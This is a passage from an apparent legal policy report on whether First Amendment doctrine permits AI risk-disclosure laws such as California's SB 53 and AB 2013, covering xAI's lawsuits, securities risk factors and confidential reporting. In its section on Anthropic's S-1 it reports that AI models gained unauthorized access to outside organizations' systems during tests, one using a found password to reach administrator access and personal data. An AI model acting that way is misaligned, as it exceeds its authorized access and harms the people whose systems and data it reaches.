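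The endorsement step is now weak because readers will tend to treat the safety team's view as Larkfield's, and a lawyer suing Larkfield certainly will. Larkfield could also draw on *AI + 1A*, in which Corbin Barthold (2026) argues for the advocacy group TechFreedom that an AI company's choice of guardrails is protected editorial control. On that view, an internal memo on what the model should refuse to explain would resemble the notes of an editorial meeting.

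In the Ninth Circuit, a required disclosure may count as opinion even if the company has already reached the conclusion it must disclose. In *X Corp.*, the court objected to making companies describe their practices in the state's terms. Larkfield's team chose its own words, but if the law requires the team's conclusion about "catastrophic risk" as the state defines it, the company can raise the same objection.

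The argument that a company is only reporting conclusions it has already reached doesn't apply to the new estimate, because Larkfield had no conclusion to report. Producing the number requires weighing uncertain factors, much as the booksellers would have had to do, even though the result looks like a measurement. The reasoning in the cigarette case doesn't help the state without evidence of the kind that exists for smoking. If Larkfield's staff think nobody can calculate such a figure, it isn't their sincere opinion either. The state would have a stronger case if it accepted "we have no estimate" as an answer. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly expect a duty to name training data sources to be easier to defend than a duty to assess the data for possible bias.

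The argument from existing conclusions applies again to the chief executive's belief, which creates a different problem. She already holds the belief, so an accurate report of it would be a fact about her. If the three steps were sufficient, the state could require her to publish it. The state could also require a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations, the example the Ninth Circuit used in *X Corp.* to show what such reasoning could permit.

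So the third step needs a limit. A report of the chief executive's belief is as factual as a report of the safety team's conclusion. But the team reached its conclusion while deciding whether to sell a product, whereas her belief is a personal conviction. The argument is more defensible if the state can require a company to report, in its own words, only the conclusions it used in a decision about its product. That would cover Larkfield's score, its threshold result and probably its team's conclusion, but not the estimate produced on demand or the chief executive's private views.

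This version works only if a judge accepts that a report about a product decision is commercial speech, so it depends on commercial speech doctrine as much as on the difference between fact and opinion. Companies could also avoid it easily. Larkfield could tell its safety team to discuss risk only in meetings, or to record scores without saying what they mean. Unlike a buyer of shares, who always has a reason for buying, an AI developer can avoid having a written opinion about catastrophe. A state could prevent this only by requiring the assessment itself, which would again make a company form a view it might not otherwise have formed.

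## What are the first lawsuits against AI disclosure laws deciding?

In the AI disclosure case that has gone furthest, Elon Musk's company xAI is asking federal judges to block AB 2013, a California law that requires it to describe the data it trained its models on. The law doesn't require companies to disclose risk judgments like the Larkfield safety team's conclusion. But the judges have to decide how much protection a company has when a state makes it publish information about an AI model, and their answer will affect risk summaries too.

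### What AB 2013 makes developers post

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, effective January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers free and paid systems released since January 2022, by companies of any size. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

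The summary must cover twelve topics, which fall into five groups:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Contents:** how many data points there are and of what types, and whether they include copyrighted or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and first used it.
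- **Synthetic data:** whether the developer used data generated for the purpose instead of collected from the world.
- **Purpose:** how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

Nearly all of this is a matter of record. Only the last group requires a company to explain itself, and even then the company doesn't have to evaluate a danger.

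AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. The summaries companies have posted so far don't reveal much. OpenAI's sorts its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data, and xAI's also names broad groups, such as public internet data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without suing, and that the attorney general hadn't yet explained how much detail was enough.

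### What xAI argues

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It set out three claims in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One is that California would be taking its property without compensation, because facts about its datasets are trade secrets that lose their value once rivals know them. Another is that the law is too vague, since a developer can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

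The third claim is about speech. xAI argued for strict scrutiny because the law makes it say particular things it would rather not say, as the laws in *Riley* and *X Corp.* did to fundraisers and social media companies. It also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, because the law exempts developers of security and defense systems and some of its supporters hoped the summaries would expose biased data. xAI inferred that the state wanted to influence what models say by pressuring developers over the data that goes into them. Sokhansanj thought the exemption argument was weak because excusing defense systems doesn't obviously favor anyone's opinions.

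As a fallback, xAI argued that AB 2013 fails even intermediate scrutiny because it doesn't help consumers. According to xAI, people care how a model performs, few could judge its quality from the size and sources of its datasets, and competitors could make much better use of the information.

Some of xAI's arguments against AB 2013 would help California defend SB 53. xAI argued that AB 2013 offers the public little because it "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers", and that reports from people who test models are far more useful to consumers than raw data. SB 53 requires large developers to provide something close to both risk warnings and test reports. xAI could still oppose SB 53 without contradicting itself, because its main argument is that the state can't compel this kind of speech without passing strict scrutiny. But it would have trouble claiming that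 the public has no use for test results.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech under the Ninth Circuit's broader definition, which doesn't require speech to propose a sale. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on certain medical data, and he saw nothing political in that. Some people will use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but he thought consumers were entitled to choose on that basis too. He also noticed that the phrase about biased data in xAI's motion came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or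 the law itself.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out in its brief for the state that Bernal thought AB 2013 differed from the content-moderation law in *X Corp.*, the obvious precedent against it. Unlike that law, AB 2013 doesn't single out a controversial kind of data or require developers to say what they think of the data.

Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial, which would have favored Zauderer review. He didn't apply that test because the Supreme Court has so rarely used it outside misleading advertising. That reason is surprising from a trial judge in California, because the Ninth Circuit doesn't limit the test to deception.

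So Bernal applied the Central Hudson test. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he could imagine evidence that would change the outcome. xAI might show that high-level summaries hardly help anyone make an important decision, or that California could inform consumers while requiring companies to disclose less. The state might show that it had a purpose beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity.

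The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but he ruled against it because a preliminary injunction requires more than a real chance of winning. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The ruling's weak point is its treatment of missing evidence. Under the Central Hudson test, the state has to justify its law, and in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that whoever has the burden of proof at trial also has it when a judge considers a preliminary injunction. If the record didn't show whether the summaries would help consumers, that should arguably have counted against California, but Bernal counted it against xAI. He could answer that the benefit was plain from common sense, as the Ninth Circuit thought it was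 for Oregon's drug-price reports, but he weakened that answer by also saying that the benefit remained to be seen.

### The appeal

Bernal paused the case in his court while xAI appealed, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI filed its opening brief in May 2026, after merging with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The brief attacked the gap in Bernal's reasoning. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that California had offered no interest to justify the law except consumer curiosity, and that Bernal had speculated that the state might come up with a better one.

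xAI argued that the summaries aren't commercial speech because they don't propose a sale and it has no economic motive to publish them. It also argued that the Oregon ruling, on which Bernal had relied, was different because drug makers there report to an agency, while AI developers must address the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that Oregon then publishes the reports unless they contain confidential trade secrets.

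xAI also compared the two questions about purpose to the opinions that doomed the law in *X Corp.* The nonprofit answered that nobody argues about why developers clean their data. That is probably right, though it would be a poor defense of a question about why a developer thought its model safe enough to release.

The nonprofit's brief also reports that xAI dropped its earlier argument that the summaries are non-factual and controversial. If so, the Ninth Circuit has little reason to explain what "controversial" means for AI, which is what a developer challenging a risk summary would most want to know.

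California's lawyers described the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). They argued that the information helps people compare systems and see where a system's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. Mentioning bias was a little risky, because xAI's viewpoint argument depends on showing that the state cares about bias. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

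Several groups filed briefs for the state:

- Two AI policy and safety associations, joined by AI researchers, argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their examples was benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions in a test during training and so scores better than it should.
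- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summaries to an ingredient label. They noted that xAI had used the same comparison at the February hearing, when it wanted to show that its data was a trade secret.
- The Knight Institute argued that large developers control nearly all information about their systems, and that people need it both as consumers and as citizens.

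The contamination example applies to risk disclosure because a dangerous-capability test is also a benchmark. If a developer had trained the model on the test questions, a high score might reflect memorized answers more than an ability to help an attacker. A state could reasonably want developers to publish the training data together with the score.

The point about citizens is true but awkward for the state, because the more a report serves voters and potential victims, the less it looks like information for a buyer. California can defend AB 2013 without that point, but its defense of SB 53 depends heavily on it.

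The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling in *Sanchez*. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had asked much the same thing in March, when it urged the Supreme Court to review Oregon's law. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) suggested that a state could make Hermès explain how it decides who can buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work.

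Citing *Sanchez*, the state could argue that its power to compel disclosure ends where a company has to express a judgment. That would be an easy position to take in defense of AB 2013, because almost nothing in a data summary requires a judgment. But the same limit would put most of an SB 53 risk assessment beyond the state's power. The attorney general has to defend both laws, so the best argument for AB 2013 could weaken the defense of SB 53.

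The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28. The Supreme Court is still considering whether to hear the Oregon case and could change the rules before or after the Ninth Circuit decides. Morgan estimates that the justices ask for the federal government's views in only about a dozen cases a term. xAI's brief in the Oregon case cites Bernal's ruling as evidence of how far the Oregon decision already reaches. In case that decision is reversed, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that the Ninth Circuit's older rulings on cell phones and sugary drinks would support AB 2013 by themselves.

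### What each ruling would mean for risk judgments

The appeals court has several ways to decide the case:

| Possible ruling | Effect on duties to disclose facts | Effect on duties to state risk judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries aren't commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applies | Few would survive | Almost none would survive |
| xAI wins under intermediate scrutiny | States need better evidence or narrower laws | States need evidence that is even harder to find |
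| California wins under intermediate scrutiny | States can require them with a decent reason | Mostly undecided |
| California wins under Zauderer review | States can require them easily | Undecided, unless the court defines "factual" or "uncontroversial" |
| xAI wins only on trade secrets or vagueness | States must allow redactions or write clearer rules | Little effect |

A win for xAI on its speech claim would have clearer implications for laws requiring risk judgments than a loss would. If California can't make a company disclose where it got its data, it can hardly make the company publish an estimate of the chance of mass death. But a ruling that the state may require facts about data wouldn't imply that it may require opinions about danger, as *Sanchez* shows.

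Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law, not just those about AI. That describes the stakes fairly, but this panel would find such a ruling hard to justify. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel can't overrule an earlier one, and the court has recently treated both drug-price explanations and emissions figures as commercial speech. The judges would have to explain why facts about a chatbot's training data are less relevant to buying the chatbot than a company's emissions are to buying its shares. A larger Ninth Circuit panel would have more freedom, and the Supreme Court would have even more.

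Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". He still thought the case was worth the effort because a loss for California would prevent Congress, as well as the states, from requiring public transparency.

If xAI won under intermediate scrutiny, the effect on SB 53 would depend on the reason. A ruling that consumer curiosity isn't a strong enough interest to justify disclosure would have little effect on it, since SB 53 is a safety law and preventing mass casualties is a much stronger interest. A ruling that California needs evidence that its summaries work would be a bigger threat. The state could survey people who choose AI models to find out whether they read the summaries, but it would be much harder to show that publishing risk assessments makes a catastrophe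 less likely.

Even if California wins under intermediate scrutiny, companies could still challenge new laws, because each one would need its own evidence. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, worries that repeated requests for injunctions could cause AI laws to pause and restart unpredictably while models keep getting more capable.

The judges may also rule narrowly, because xAI claimed only that AB 2013 violates its own speech rights, not everyone's, and has produced little evidence. They could uphold Bernal's order on the ground that xAI hasn't yet shown enough, and send the case back to him. Both sides would then have to prove their claims about who reads these summaries and why, which they have so far mostly asserted.

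### Colorado and the federal government

xAI opened a second case on April 9, 2026, this time against Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. In some ways this law is closer to the frontier safety statutes than AB 2013 is. As Colorado passed it in 2024, it covered AI systems that help decide such things as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by those systems, to publish a statement about how they managed the risk, and to tell the attorney general about known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

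Calling a risk of discrimination foreseeable is a risk judgment, and Americans disagree bitterly about discrimination. A developer could combine the arguments from two Ninth Circuit cases, saying that the state is demanding the developer's opinion about a danger, as in *Sanchez*, and that the danger is politically divisive, as in *X Corp.* If Colorado lost on that basis, the ruling might not hurt SB 53 much, because help with building a biological weapon is a less partisan subject. Colorado is also in a different federal circuit, so a ruling there wouldn't bind judges in California.

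A court may never rule on the disclosures xAI disputes. Colorado's legislators were still amending the law in the spring, and Tech Jacks Solutions noted that xAI might have to refile its suit if they changed it significantly. If they removed the disclosures, a court would have no reason to rule on them.

The federal government has sided with xAI against Colorado, in keeping with an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might make AI companies disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 could fit that description, depending on how a judge would rule on it.

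The order doesn't cancel any state law, since a president can't do that alone. The government has to persuade a court, and the most natural party to bring a free-speech claim is the company that has to speak. The government can therefore support a company's lawsuit more easily than it can bring the same claim itself.

The order also left room for disclosure requirements by directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. If xAI persuaded the courts to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013, the president's alternative would also be harder to defend.

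### Why hasn't anyone sued over the frontier safety laws?

Nobody appears to have directly challenged SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, though this report may have missed a very recent suit. Sokhansanj and Transformer treat xAI's case as an indirect threat to these laws, because xAI's arguments would also apply to them if the court accepted those arguments.

Trade secrets are part of the explanation. xAI mainly complains that AB 2013 would help its competitors, while SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a claim that the state has taken a company's property. Redaction doesn't answer the free-speech objection, but it removes a commercial reason for raising it.

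Large developers had also been publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Even xAI has one, and its injunction motion cites the xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated December 30, 2025, the day after the company sued over AB 2013. A company that has already published a framework would have to argue that only certain parts of SB 53 go too far, most likely the risk summaries. It would also have to explain to customers and legislators why it was suing to avoid discussing the risk of mass casualties.

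Developers also lose little by waiting. xAI's competitors will learn from its lawsuit how the Ninth Circuit treats AI disclosure laws, without paying for a case of their own. The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. When SB 53 took effect, no appeals court had, outside of online content, struck down a requirement much like its risk summaries. A developer deciding whether to sue today could cite *Sanchez*, which was decided less than a month ago.

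## Does it matter if the company reports to a regulator instead of the public?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish some risk summaries and to send confidential ones about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company might object to writing the confidential summaries too, but it's harder to say what freedom it loses when only officials read them.

Businesses routinely give governments information such as tax returns, workplace injury reports, and safety data for drug and aircraft approvals. Some of these reports require judgments as difficult as any in SB 53. For example, a company seeking approval for a new drug has to discuss whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Few companies have sued over these duties on free-speech grounds.

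### Why tax returns rarely cause trouble

One explanation is that such a report is part of regulating conduct. A government that taxes income has to know how much people earned, so requiring a tax return is part of collecting the tax. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which let Congress withhold money from universities whose law schools didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers. Schools might have to email students about the recruiters' visits, but the Court considered those messages incidental to a rule about access.

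An AI incident report fits this explanation well if officials use it to respond to the incident. SB 53's summaries of internal risk fit less well, because the Office of Emergency Services doesn't license models and has no power under SB 53 to stop a company from using one.

Privacy also matters, because the pupils in *Barnette* and the driver in *Wooley* objected to displaying a message to other people. The public doesn't see a confidential tax return, so the return can't make the taxpayer look like a supporter of the tax or crowd out the taxpayer's other speech. The same reasoning would justify requiring confidential reports of AI risk judgments as easily as confidential records, provided the agency kept them secret.

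A state could also appeal to tradition. Justice Frank Murphy sided with the pupils in *Barnette*, but accepted that the "essential operations" of government may require some compelled speech, such as testimony in court. Witnesses had to testify long before the First Amendment existed. Frontier AI reporting has no such history, so a state would have to persuade a judge to define the tradition broadly, perhaps as safety reporting by dangerous industries.

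### The hedge fund that wanted secrecy

All three explanations appear in the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), which is probably the most useful ruling for a state that wants confidential reports. Investment managers who control at least $100 million in securities have to report their holdings to the SEC every quarter. The SEC publishes the holdings unless it grants an exemption or agrees to keep them confidential.

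Full Value was a hedge fund that bought shares in companies and pressed their managers to make changes. It feared that publicity would push up the price of shares it was still buying, so it asked the SEC for secrecy but refused to provide the details such a request requires, including a description of its investment strategy and an explanation of why disclosure would harm it.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that the SEC could demand the fund's holdings for itself. She did not decide whether it could publish them, because the fund might still win an exemption. The SEC was the fund's only audience, and she saw no attempt to manipulate public debate. She compared the filing to a tax return and to evidence in court. Because securities regulation involves "a different balance of concerns", she found that the requirement only had to be a rational means of achieving its purpose. The Supreme Court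 refused to hear the fund's appeal, as Stride (2011) reported in *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*.

A state could cite the ruling to defend requiring more than records, because a fund that explains its strategy and predicts the harm from publicity is giving its own view of the future. But the fund had asked for special treatment, and the SEC needed the explanation to decide whether to grant it. Brown also wrote that the filing didn't raise "the same constitutional concerns" as cases like *Barnette*, which doesn't necessarily mean it raised none.

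### Donor lists and *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*

Ten years later, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder to argue that the First Amendment has no bearing on private reports to officials. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. According to the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit had at one point let him collect the lists as long as he didn't publish them. The Supreme Court held the whole requirement invalid by six votes to three.

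Donors to an unpopular cause may stop giving if they think any official will see their names. They also had reason to doubt the state's promise of secrecy, because California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential documents online. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", its test for demands that burden freedom of association. The government must show that the demand is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored, though it needn't be the least restrictive option. California failed the test because it collected lists from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate fraud. It could have asked for a particular charity's list when it had a reason to.

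The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) points out that the Internal Revenue Service collects the same donor information. The Court left that practice in place and observed that collecting taxes and granting tax exemptions may raise different issues. This is fairly good evidence that a reporting requirement is safest when the report serves some regulatory task. An agency can more easily justify demanding a list it needs for a decision than one it might consult someday.

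Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in her dissent that the ruling could reach beyond charities, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). In April 2026 the Court extended some protection to groups under state investigation. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. The justices held unanimously that the group could sue in federal court because the subpoena injured it as soon as the state issued it, even though no court had enforced it, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*.

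Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that demands for donor information deter donors "even when those demands contemplate disclosure only to government officials", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). But he called the question before the Court "narrow", according to Angelus News, and didn't decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

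Both cases protect people who want to support a group without the government knowing. An AI developer's risk assessment doesn't usually reveal who supports a group, so a judge could accept that the First Amendment covers a confidential assessment and still apply a less demanding test than the one California failed.

### What the Ninth Circuit does with private reports

In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the donor case and ruled against California's child-safety assessments, even though they were confidential and linked to data regulation. A state therefore can't rely on secrecy alone in the Ninth Circuit, and it needs a closer connection between the report and the conduct being regulated.

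Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement fared better in court, in *Stolfi*. PhRMA reads the ruling as applying intermediate scrutiny to a broad class of "government reporting requirements", and calls this a "novel test" in its reply brief (2026). If that reading is right, a report to an agency about a product on sale can get the milder intermediate test even if the report doesn't propose a sale.

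By that reasoning, SB 53's confidential summaries are further from any transaction than the summaries a developer has to publish, because they cover models that it uses internally and may never sell. A judge who cared mainly about commercial speech would therefore find the confidential duty harder to uphold, though one who cared mainly about secrecy would find it easier.

If strict scrutiny applied, confidentiality would still help California. A challenger couldn't propose private reporting as a less restrictive alternative, because the reports are already private. Confidentiality also suits the law's purpose better than it did in *NetChoice*, because an emergency office can prepare for a danger that only its staff have read about. California would want to show what the office does with the summaries, because the state made so little use of the donor lists.

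The public has to trust the officials in return. If a summary contained a mistake, outside researchers couldn't find it. Even a law that makes publication the default can leave a lot of information secret. By May 2020, according to Koh, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, and PhRMA put the number above 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon hadn't published any of that material.

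### Risk factors in securities law

Securities law is the closest thing to a long tradition of requiring companies to make their risk judgments public. Since the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to offer shares to the American public has generally had to file a registration statement describing its business. SEC rules now require a "risk factors" section, in which the company identifies for itself the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky and explains how each one affects the company or its shares.

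Deciding whether a risk is material takes judgment. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, twice the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing $1 billion. The company therefore can't ignore a disaster just because it is unlikely, even though it may have no good way to estimate that probability.

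Companies have practical reasons not to fight this duty. Shareholders who lose money will struggle to claim that a company deceived them about a danger it described, so company lawyers usually want more warnings. Companies also write the warnings themselves. And a company about to sell shares is reluctant to sue the agency that reviews its paperwork.

The legal reasons are also strong. A prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors, offers something for sale, so it counts as commercial speech even on the narrowest definition. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that governments can regulate without violating the First Amendment, and Brown relied on that passage in *Full Value*. The Court gave little explanation, which leaves room for a challenge. After *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling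 on corporate political spending, Truth on the Market's *The First Amendment, the securities laws and hedge funds* (2011) predicted that "Speech about capitalism finally may get the same protection as, say, pornography," but companies still write risk factors fifteen years later.

This reasoning probably doesn't reach very far beyond investors. ELR's *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2014) summarizes the D.C. Circuit's first ruling against the conflict-minerals statement. The court refused to relax its review just because Congress had put the requirement in the securities laws. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress could make companies report their directors' political ideologies.

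SB 261, California's climate-risk law, required predictions like those common in the risk factors that companies disclose to investors. If the Ninth Circuit's objection to speculation applied everywhere, much of a typical prospectus would be open to a First Amendment challenge. The difference must be largely that a prospectus accompanies an offer of shares, while SB 261 covered companies whether or not they were offering any.

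### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes wording of the kind that SEC rules prescribe, stating that no regulator has approved the shares and that "Any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense." The risk factors begin on page 26. They fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

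ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's warnings. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said its best models had already shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and it described its own safeguards as "incomplete".

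The filing also contains ordinary records of incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

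The risk judgments in Anthropic's S-1 are less revealing than its page count suggests, so SB 53 may still add something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that such documents are mostly boilerplate. The sentence about existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised", so it reports that people are worried without quite committing the company to a view, and it gives no probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has voluntarily given a much more specific estimate than the compulsory filing does, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

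The filing also describes catastrophe largely as a business problem, because the SEC's rule covers business risks. For example, Nolan quotes a warning that the harm from an AI disaster might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." A company needn't mention a danger to strangers that wouldn't materially affect the investment. It also writes its risk factors when it sells shares or files periodic reports, not each time it releases a model. Fortune (2026) noted in September that AI companies would have to disclose their risks before going public, but a developer can avoid this duty by staying private.

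### Other routes to the same information

A state could also try to learn about AI risk, or help the public learn about it, without making a company publish its own judgment. It would give something up each time:

| Route | What the company has to say | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test models and keep records | Nothing in public, though it may have to write down its findings | The results, unless someone else releases them |
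| Access for outside evaluators | Answers and documents, given to the evaluators | The company's own conclusion, and whatever the evaluators have to keep secret |
| Whistleblower protection | A notice telling employees their rights | Regular and complete reporting |
| The government's own published evaluations | Nothing, if officials can test the model without help | Evidence about unreleased models and private safeguards |
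| Conditions on government purchases | Whatever the contract requires | Information from companies that don't sell to the government, and anything the agency keeps to itself |
| Liability for false voluntary statements | Nothing | Anything the company chooses not to mention |

A duty to test compels little speech if the state requires only scores, not a written opinion on what they mean. Inspecting the test records raises a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police couldn't make hotels show their guest registers without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The Court didn't question the duty to keep the registers.

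Requiring a company to let in evaluators is much like requiring a law school to let in recruiters. The evaluators publish their opinions under their own names, so readers won't mistake those opinions for the company's. Illinois gives up part of this advantage by requiring each developer to post its auditor's report on the developer's own website, although the state could have posted the reports itself.

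The government can also publish its own findings about AI models, the kind of alternative the Supreme Court suggested in *Riley*. Officials can buy access to a released model like anyone else. To test an unreleased model, they need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access, as well as staff who can run the tests. Their findings may also depend on who is in office.

A legislature can require companies both to report to a regulator and to publish. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested that frontier developers should test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish what they found, and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. That authority would strengthen the state's case for requiring private reports, because the agency would need them to make decisions. The duty to publish would remain as open to challenge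 as it is in SB 53.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no official thought to ask about, but they choose when to speak and may know only some of the facts. Fortune described employees of AI companies asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep building a technology that could cause catastrophe. Such a warning may be valuable, but it can't replace a test report on every model.

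As a customer, the government can ask for almost any document about what it is buying. It has less freedom to use its money to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV.

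Courts are still deciding how much pressure the government may put on AI companies as their customer. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A trial judge found in August that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment, but a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation in September, according to Nolan. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Given this dispute, a developer might reasonably worry that it could lose more than one contract by answering a purchasing officer frankly.

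Liability for false statements raises the fewest free-speech problems, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. But liability alone gives a cautious company a reason to say less. Securities law avoids this by combining liability with a duty to speak. Investors can sue Anthropic if its risk factors mislead them, and the company couldn't have protected itself by leaving the section blank.

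## Which AI risk disclosures could survive a challenge?

No court has ruled on a law that requires an AI company to disclose its own judgment about danger, so forecasts have to rely on cases about emissions, drug prices, weedkiller and library books. The forecasts in the table are for the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal about SB 53, and they assume no change in the law after early December 2026. The xAI appeal and the petition in the Oregon drug-price case could change most of them. Confidence in each forecast depends on how closely the precedents agree.

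| Duty | Likely test | Closest precedent | Would it survive? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident to the state | Intermediate scrutiny or something easier | *Full Value* (hedge fund filings) | Very likely | High |
| Publish test methods and results | Intermediate scrutiny | *Sanchez* (a company's own emissions) | Likely | Fairly high |
| Publish an existing safety framework | Zauderer review or intermediate scrutiny | *Volokh v. James* (moderation policies) | Likely | Moderate |
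| Publish whether a model crossed the company's own thresholds | Intermediate scrutiny | *Sanchez*, against the conflict-minerals case | Slightly better than even, if the threshold is a number | Low |
| Publish a summary of the company's catastrophic-risk assessment | Strict scrutiny | *Sanchez* (climate-risk reports) | Probably not | Low |
| Display a warning that the state wrote | Intermediate scrutiny | *Wheat Growers* (glyphosate) | Unlikely | Fairly high |
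| Publish a probability of catastrophe | Strict scrutiny | *Sanchez* and *Book People* (library books) | Very unlikely | Fairly high |
| Publish an executive's personal belief | Strict scrutiny | *Barnette* (the flag salute) | Almost certainly not | Very high |

### Incident reports, test results and frameworks

The state's best argument for incident reports is that officials need to know about an accident to respond to it. Incident reports also avoid the flaw that made California's blanket collection of donor lists unconstitutional, because only developers that have had an incident must file them.

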